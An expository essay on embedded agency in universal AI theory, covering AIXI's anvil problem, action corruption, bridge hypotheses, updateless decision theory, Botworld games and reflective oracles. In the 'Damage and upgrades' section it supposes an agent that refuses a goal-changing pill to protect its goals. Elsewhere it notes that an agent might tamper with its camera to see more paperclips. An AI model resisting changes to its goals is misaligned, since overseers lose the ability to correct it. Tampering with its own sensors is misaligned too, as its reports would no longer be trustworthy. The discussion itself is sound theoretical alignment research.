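### When damage changes AIXI's actions

The same anonymous specialist had an argument that doesn't rely on pain or punishment. Suppose that from step 718 onward, a change to the hardware makes AIXI's body stretch out its right arm whenever AIXI chooses the left. To AIXI, this is an environment in which choosing "left" moves the right arm. If the change is computable, AIXI's hypothesis class already includes that environment, so AIXI can learn about the change as it learns about anything else. If the change is not computable, AIXI cannot fully understand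 it, but neither can any computable agent.

This assumes that AIXI's history contains the action it chose. If the fault is in the wiring between the processor and the arm, the history will contain "left" and AIXI will notice the mismatch. But if the fault is in the processor, the machine may record "right", and AIXI will see no mismatch. It would learn to protect its wiring but learn nothing about its processor, much as the commenter on the laptop argument predicted.

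Wyeth called such changes action corruption and explained why AIXI's usual definition handles them badly. That definition makes AIXI the best policy from the start, which doesn't determine what it does after a history containing actions it would never have chosen. The natural extension is to accept the recorded actions and carry on from there. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game. In Wyeth's version, AIXI treats the corrupted actions as if a friend had been playing badly while it watched and had then handed over the controller, so the bad moves aren't evidence about how the game works.

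Wyeth's alternative is to have AIXI ignore the recorded actions. It keeps only its percepts and recomputes what it would have chosen at each step, starting from the first. Wyeth and Hutter had disagreed about the anvil for some time before they realized that they were making different assumptions about what AIXI does after such a history.

In Xia's magnet example, suppose that AIXI's arm normally fails in 1 percent of lifts, and that a magnet on the processor turns every "lift" into "rest". If AIXI trusts its records, it sees that it rested and the arm stayed still, which it would expect with or without the magnet. If it recomputes its actions, it sees that it chose to lift and the arm stayed still. Each such failure is 100 times as likely if the magnet prevents lifting as if it does nothing. Ten failures raise the odds that the magnet prevents lifting by a factor of 10 to the power 20, enough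 to make up for 66 extra bits in the program for that hypothesis.

Wyeth proved a general result about this. Let *m* be the true environment, and let *f* give the probability that the body carries out action *a′* when AIXI chose *a*. One can treat the corruption as part of the world by defining an altered environment *m_f*. For a single step,

$$m_f(\text{percept} \mid a) = \sum_{a'} f(a' \mid a)\, m(\text{percept} \mid a')$$

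Over longer histories, *f* may also depend on earlier percepts and on the actions the body carried out before. The theorem is

$$V_m^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{m_f}^{\,\pi}$$

Here π is ordinary AIXI, π_off is the version that recomputes its actions, and *f* ∘ π_off is that version with its actions corrupted by *f*. *V* is the expected reward of the policy written above it in the environment written below it. The corrupted agent has the same expected reward in *m* as uncorrupted ordinary AIXI has in *m_f*, because the two agents make the same choices after the same percepts and *m_f* gives those percepts the same probabilities. If lifting gives a reward of 1, resting gives 0.2 and half of all lifts turn into rests, the agent is in the same position as an AIXI in a world where choosing to lift gives 0.6 on average.

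The theorem requires AIXI to break ties between equally good actions in a fixed way, remember its percepts correctly and recompute its past choices without error. It therefore doesn't cover Bensinger's case of an AIXI that tampers with its own memory. For AIXI to learn what the corruption does, *f* also has to be computable, so that *m_f* is in its hypothesis class, and AIXI's percepts have to reveal what its body did. Even then, AIXI can do badly in *m_f*, as it can in any other environment.

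Wyeth gives a further, informal argument that AIXI can learn to avoid the anvil. Suppose that before releasing AIXI, its engineers show it plenty of data about the world and disturb its processor without doing lasting harm. The disturbances follow the laws of physics, so once AIXI has learned those laws, a hypothesis that also applies them to the processor takes few extra bits to specify. That hypothesis gains weight with every disturbance it predicts correctly. It also implies that dropping an anvil on the processor would permanently corrupt AIXI's actions, perhaps with zero reward from then on, so AIXI avoids doing so. AIXI can reach this conclusion while still assuming that its choices come from outside the world.

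This answers the argument about the processor better than anything in the 2014 debate, because AIXI now has evidence that the processor matters. But nobody has proved that AIXI would generalize from a magnet to an anvil, or shown how many disturbances it would need. This answer also assumes that the machine runs a very good approximation of AIXI. A cruder approximation might recompute its past choices with more computing time than it originally had, get different answers, and conclude that something had corrupted its actions even though nobody had touched the hardware.

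## Should a reasoner model itself as part of its world?

With the right records, AIXI may learn that its processor matters, but its hypotheses still treat its choices as coming from outside the world. Bensinger wanted a reasoner that places itself inside the world from the start. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* introduces the idea with Cai, an imaginary reasoner that has to predict a sequence of colors.

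### Cai's two hypotheses

Cai sees four colors at a time, each cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M). So far it has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY. Cai believes it is the black tile at the center of a grid of nine tiles, each of which is black, white or gray and changes by fixed laws. It can sense only the tiles directly below, to the left, above and to the right, so it interprets the four colors as showing those tiles, in that order.

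Hypothesis A has a simple link between tiles and colors: black looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta. Its physics is more complicated. A gray tile and a white tile that touch exchange shades, except that a white tile with white on one side and gray on the opposite side turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third white one.

Hypothesis B keeps only the exchange of gray and white. To fit the colors, it needs a more complicated link, in which a gray tile above Cai looks cyan instead of magenta.

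The table follows the five tiles that change, in the order left, upper left, top, upper right, right. The other four stay black.

| Step | What Cai sees | Tiles under A | Tiles under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | white, white, white, white, gray | white, white, white, white, gray |
| 2 | CYYY | white, white, white, gray, white | white, white, white, gray, white |
| 3 | CYCM | white, white, black, white, gray | white, white, gray, white, gray |
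| 4 | CYYY | white, white, white, gray, white | white, gray, white, gray, white |
| 5 | not yet seen | white, white, black, white, gray | gray, white, gray, white, gray |

Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. For the next step, A predicts CYCM and B predicts CMCM, so the second color will rule out at least one of them.

Bensinger calls the link between tiles and colors a bridge hypothesis. Cai has to weigh the complexity of both the bridge and the physics. If Cai applies no penalty to complicated bridges, it could decide that the universe is a single apricot and connect each of the apricot's atoms to some elaborate experience. If the penalty is too large, Cai would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations.

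Cai's designers could avoid the problem by programming in one bridge as an axiom. Bensinger objects that designers don't know for certain how a machine's perceptions arise from physics, and that the relationship may change when the hardware does. If the designers had fixed A's bridge and Cai then saw CMCM, it would have to invent stranger and stranger physics to explain the magenta. Bensinger therefore wants Cai to assign probabilities to bridges and update them on evidence.

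One reader replied that bridges aren't logically necessary. Cai could write each hypothesis as a single program that outputs colors, with no separate bridge, and make the same predictions. This is correct, and AIXI's programs already work this way. The rule for reading percepts out of a simulated world is a bridge, even if no one labels it as one. So AIXI can learn how its camera images correspond to the world, but the more serious complaint is about the rest of the machine.

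### Damage and upgrades

Bensinger argued in *Bridge Collapse* (2014) that an agent behind the Cartesian barrier has trouble with much more than death, because its hypotheses allow the environment to send it percepts but not to alter its memory or program. His examples include a pill that changes the agent's memories and a modification that would make Cai smell its surroundings instead of seeing them in color. Bensinger also distinguished this fault from the anvil problem, since an agent could place its computation outside the world without expecting its experience to last forever.

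Suppose Cai wants as many gray tiles as possible and has a sensor on its left side. If it has a bridge hypothesis that connects its perceptions to that sensor, it can work out that losing the sensor would make its actions fit the world less well and so produce fewer gray tiles. It can reason the same way about the part of its hardware that stores its goals, and refuse a pill that would change them. Unlike Xia's trainers, its programmers don't need to anticipate each danger.

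V_V again replied that an ordinary agent can learn to avoid whatever would permanently cut off its rewards. Bensinger accepted that if some crude fix made AIXI's mistakes harmless, nobody would need to give up Solomonoff induction, but he doubted that one fix could cover everything useful an agent might know about the physical conditions its computations depend on. V_V then questioned whether the distinction was fundamental. V_V argued that a smart enough agent would learn a model of itself if that helped it predict, just as people begin as intuitive dualists and later accept that drugs and injuries affect their thinking.

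V_V's argument works better for damage than for upgrades. Damage produces failures that an agent can observe, and Wyeth's version of AIXI can learn from them. Upgrades don't matter to AIXI, which already has unlimited computing power, but any machine that approximates it would benefit from a faster processor. To recognize that benefit, the machine would have to understand that the processor produces its choices. Yudkowsky made the related point in the same thread that a system's model of how it works is central to changing itself without losing its goals.

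### Naturalistic programs inside AIXI

Cyan objected in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI* that if naturalized induction is a computer program, AIXI's hypothesis class already includes it. Bensinger agreed that the class contains programs that treat themselves as physical objects. For example, AIXI can simulate human scientists, including experts on AIXI who could advise it on how to look after its hardware.

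Bensinger replied that AIXI has no good rule for when to trust such an expert. No hypothesis in the class identifies AIXI as the machine the expert is talking about, and Bensinger saw no reason to think the expert's program would start with a sensible probability.

AIXI's rule is to weigh programs by their length and their past predictions. For anything AIXI can test repeatedly, this supports Cyan's view. If the expert's program is 1,000 bits long, it needs at most about 1,000 bits' worth of better predictions to overtake its rivals, and AIXI will then predict as the expert does. The first anvil is the exception, because AIXI's past percepts can't distinguish the expert from a rival that disagrees with it only about that anvil.

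### Does updateless decision theory already solve this?

*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* credits Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Wei Dai with suggesting a way to avoid bridge hypotheses. Dai had proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent chooses in advance a policy that gives an action for every input it might receive, and it never updates its probabilities for different worlds.

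In the comments on *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, the reader cousin_it explained how this would work. The agent has a complete description of its own program and a prior over programs that describe worlds. One of those worlds might be a grid of tiles that contains a computer running the agent. The agent tries to prove statements of the form "if my program responds to inputs in this way, that world will turn out this way". It can find itself without being told what a transistor is, by proving that some process in the world responds to inputs exactly as its program does.

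Another defender compared this to Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who knows the theorem is true can predict that a computer searching for a counterexample will fail, even if they don't know how the computer is built. The output of the agent's program is also a mathematical fact, and it has physical consequences wherever a machine runs that program. If an anvil destroys the machine, less of the world depends on the agent's choices, and an agent that needs those choices to reach its goals would see this as a loss.

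Bensinger thought UDT was the only known approach that might avoid the problem, but admitted to not understanding it well enough to judge. Yudkowsky was less impressed and listed what it leaves open:

- which worlds to consider, and how probable each one is
- how exactly to recognize the processes in a world that run the agent's program
- how to reason about objects without simulating every atom
- how an agent made of parts should modify itself
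- what to do when the boundary of the senses isn't fixed, as when the agent adds a new sensor

UDT's defender conceded that the first item was unsolved but hoped that a good theory of uncertainty about mathematical facts would solve several others. An agent may be unsure whether a machine runs its program, just as it may be unsure whether a machine is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem. Any general intelligence has to handle such doubts, so the defender considered the problem of bridges solved once it had become part of this larger problem. Yudkowsky disagreed, because the larger problem was still open.

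Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here. A bridge hypothesis was mainly meant to let a reasoner recognize which physical processes run its own program. Still, the defender's argument is a good reason to think bridge hypotheses don't need to be a special kind of belief.

UDT also has a difficulty that AIXI doesn't have. As cousin_it pointed out, UDT's designers must define its goals in terms of the world's most basic components. People who want paperclips know what a paperclip looks like, but they don't know how to describe one in terms of the ultimate laws of physics.

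### Goals about the world

In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, jimrandomh suggested a similar change to AIXI's goals, arguing that an agent that values only what comes through a sensory channel has "already lost". If the agent instead valued states of its world-model, jimrandomh argued, it could find itself in that model, and the self-modeling problem would vanish. Designers would still have to decide what the agent should value.

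Others replied that an agent only has direct access to its perceptions, and that nobody knew how to write a program that could find a copy of itself in an arbitrary simulated universe. Alex Mennen had already designed a variant of AIXI that values the state of its environment. Bensinger still classed it as Cartesian because its computation remains outside that environment. Such an agent might tamper with its camera to see more paperclips and believe that it had created them.

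Mennen's design shows that jimrandomh had combined two separate questions. Unlike AIXI, an agent with goals about the world has a reason to care about what happens after its last percept, but those goals don't identify which part of the world is making its decisions.

### A game that AIXItl cannot win

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned the complaint into a definite result in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*. The paper uses Botworld, a toy world in which each robot's program is a physical part of the robot that other robots can inspect.

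The game has two squares and lasts five steps. The player's robot starts in the left square with cargo worth $1. A second robot, Omega, starts in the right square with cargo worth $100. The player's score is the value of everything that robots in the left square hold at the end. Omega will drop its cargo on the third step, but only if it can see that the player's robot has committed to dropping its own.

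Omega can't simulate a huge program to find out what it will do, so it checks that the first eight memory registers contain a short, simple program that drops the cargo and then waits. To win, the player's robot has to move right, replace its running program with the simple one, make the trade, load a new program to pick up the $100, and go home.

AIXItl can't do this, however many times it plays, because it controls only the register that holds its next action, and the game requires it to change the registers that hold its program. AIXI would fail for the same reason in a version of Botworld that could run it. A tiny program written for this game collects the $100 every time. So the claim that AIXItl is better than every other program with the same limits on length and running time is false once AIXItl is part of the world.

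In a second game, the opponent reacts to the agent's heat, so no one has to read the agent's program. Each player gets 2 points if they cooperate. The agent can instead exploit its opponent and get 3 points while the opponent gets nothing, but working out how takes a great deal of computation, which gives off heat. If the opponent detects heat, it defects and both get 1 point. A sensible agent would avoid the computation and take the 2 points. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs at every step, so it always heats up and gets only 1 point.

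One reader objected that the winning program in Botworld succeeds because its author knew the rules, not because it is non-Cartesian. If AIXItl could rewrite itself, it would probably replace itself with something useless. Soares had already admitted that the winning program is hardly a rational agent. The objection shows that the ability to self-modify isn't enough, but AIXItl would lose even if it knew every rule, because it can't carry out the winning moves.

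The game therefore concerns what AIXItl can do, while the anvil problem concerns what AIXI expects to happen. An AIXItl that always lost to Omega might still take great care to protect its hardware.

Soares preferred to work with models that build the agent into the world, such as Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 model. In the most extreme version of that model, the agent is only a collection of bits in the environment's memory, and the environment can change those bits like any others. Yudkowsky, in a discussion copied into the comments on *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, called the model basically Cartesian because it gives the agent a separate tape. Joshua Fox answered that the tape is only a visual aid, since the environment uses it like the rest of its memory, and he was right about the mathematics. Wyeth and Hutter instead doubt that the model assumes enough to be a useful theory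 of intelligence.

### Reflective oracles

AIXI can't include itself among its hypotheses because it is harder to compute than any of them. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor removed this obstacle by giving the agent and its environments access to the same reflective oracle.

An oracle in this sense is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than one half?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. This seems to invite a paradox, because a program could ask this about itself, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, making any definite answer wrong.

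The solution is to let the oracle answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time. The probability then equals the threshold of one half, so a random answer is allowed.

To choose between two actions, an agent has to determine which has the higher expected reward, and the oracle can answer this too. The agent is therefore a program that uses the oracle, like the environments in its class. Unlike ordinary AIXI, this "reflective AIXI" can consider the hypothesis that the machine in the room is computing its choices.

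Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can make guesses that converge on the answers of some reflective oracle. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They also consider it seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. The upgrades that worried Bensinger therefore remain a problem.

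AIXI assumes that it will always choose the best action later. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, so it instead predicts its later actions and plans only one step ahead. However, it treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it learns nothing directly about its policy from learning how the world works.

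Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) moves further from AIXI and gives no sensory channel a special status. Its hypotheses describe a physical universe together with the results of computations, and the agent uses them to work out which programs the universe is running, including the agent's own.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter studied a much simpler change. By their account, most people had assumed it would fail, but nobody had analyzed it in detail. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given and predict only percepts. In "joint AIXI", each hypothesis assigns a probability to the entire history of actions and percepts, so a single program can explain both. That program could simulate physics, including the agent's own machine.

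Let ξ_U be the Solomonoff mixture over such histories. After a history *h* and an action *a*, joint AIXI predicts the percept *e* with probability

$$\xi^U(e \mid h,a) = \frac{\xi_U(hae)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under these predictions. It differs from ordinary AIXI in the denominator, which includes the probability of the action, so hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight.

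Suppose joint AIXI has two hypotheses that it considers equally likely. If its processor is sound, it will choose "work" rather than "rest" with probability 0.9 and receive a reward of 1 whatever it does. If its processor is faulty, it will choose "work" with probability 0.1 and receive nothing. Ordinary AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from either action. Joint AIXI treats working as evidence of a sound processor, so it expects 0.9 from working and 0.1 from resting.

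Joint AIXI can treat its own actions as evidence about its hardware, as the critics wanted. But it also prefers to work when working makes no difference to the reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for, including things the action doesn't cause.

The effect depends on letting one hypothesis describe the agent and its environment jointly. If each hypothesis instead combines a policy with an independent environment, as in Self-AIXI, the policy's probabilities cancel out, so the predictions match ordinary AIXI's up to a constant factor.

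Joint AIXI's own policy isn't in its hypothesis class, so Wyeth and Hutter couldn't use the usual proofs that it will learn. They considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, in a simple environment where action 1 brings a reward of 1 and action 0 brings a reward of 0. They proved that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct rewards falls to zero as the sequence gets longer, so it never fully learns that the reward equals the action.

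Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, whatever the actions are. If the shortest description of the environment is 10 bits long, AIXI's mixture always gives the full series of correct rewards a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. This limits how often AIXI can assign a low probability to the correct reward.

Wyeth and Hutter also proved that if Solomonoff normalization rescales joint AIXI's predictions so that they always add up to 1, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment that keeps sending percepts, even when an adversary picks the actions. The probability it assigns to the correct next percept approaches 1.

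Together, the two theorems show what goes wrong in the copying environment. Normalization only redistributes the missing probability, so joint AIXI's probability for the wrong reward must shrink to zero even without it. Its probability that no percept will come does not shrink to zero. If that missing probability represents death, joint AIXI keeps assigning some probability to its imminent death in a world where nothing can hurt it. This is nearly the opposite of the fault Bensinger found in AIXI.

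Normalization fixes this by ruling out the possibility that the percepts end, though the agent could still represent death as a permanent state with zero reward.

These results don't show that joint AIXI would do badly in practice, because it would pick its own actions and might never pick the sequence that defeats it. Wyeth and Hutter also didn't prove that it would protect its hardware or that it would destroy it. They don't know whether the normalized version can learn environments that involve chance, though they think a proof for the adversarial case is unlikely.

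They also describe another mixture that may work better. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before averaging the results, so an action no longer changes the hypotheses' weights. It assigns any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns, so it can learn the copying environment. Within an individual hypothesis, actions can still count as evidence, but the hypothesis gains or loses weight only according to how well it predicts percepts.
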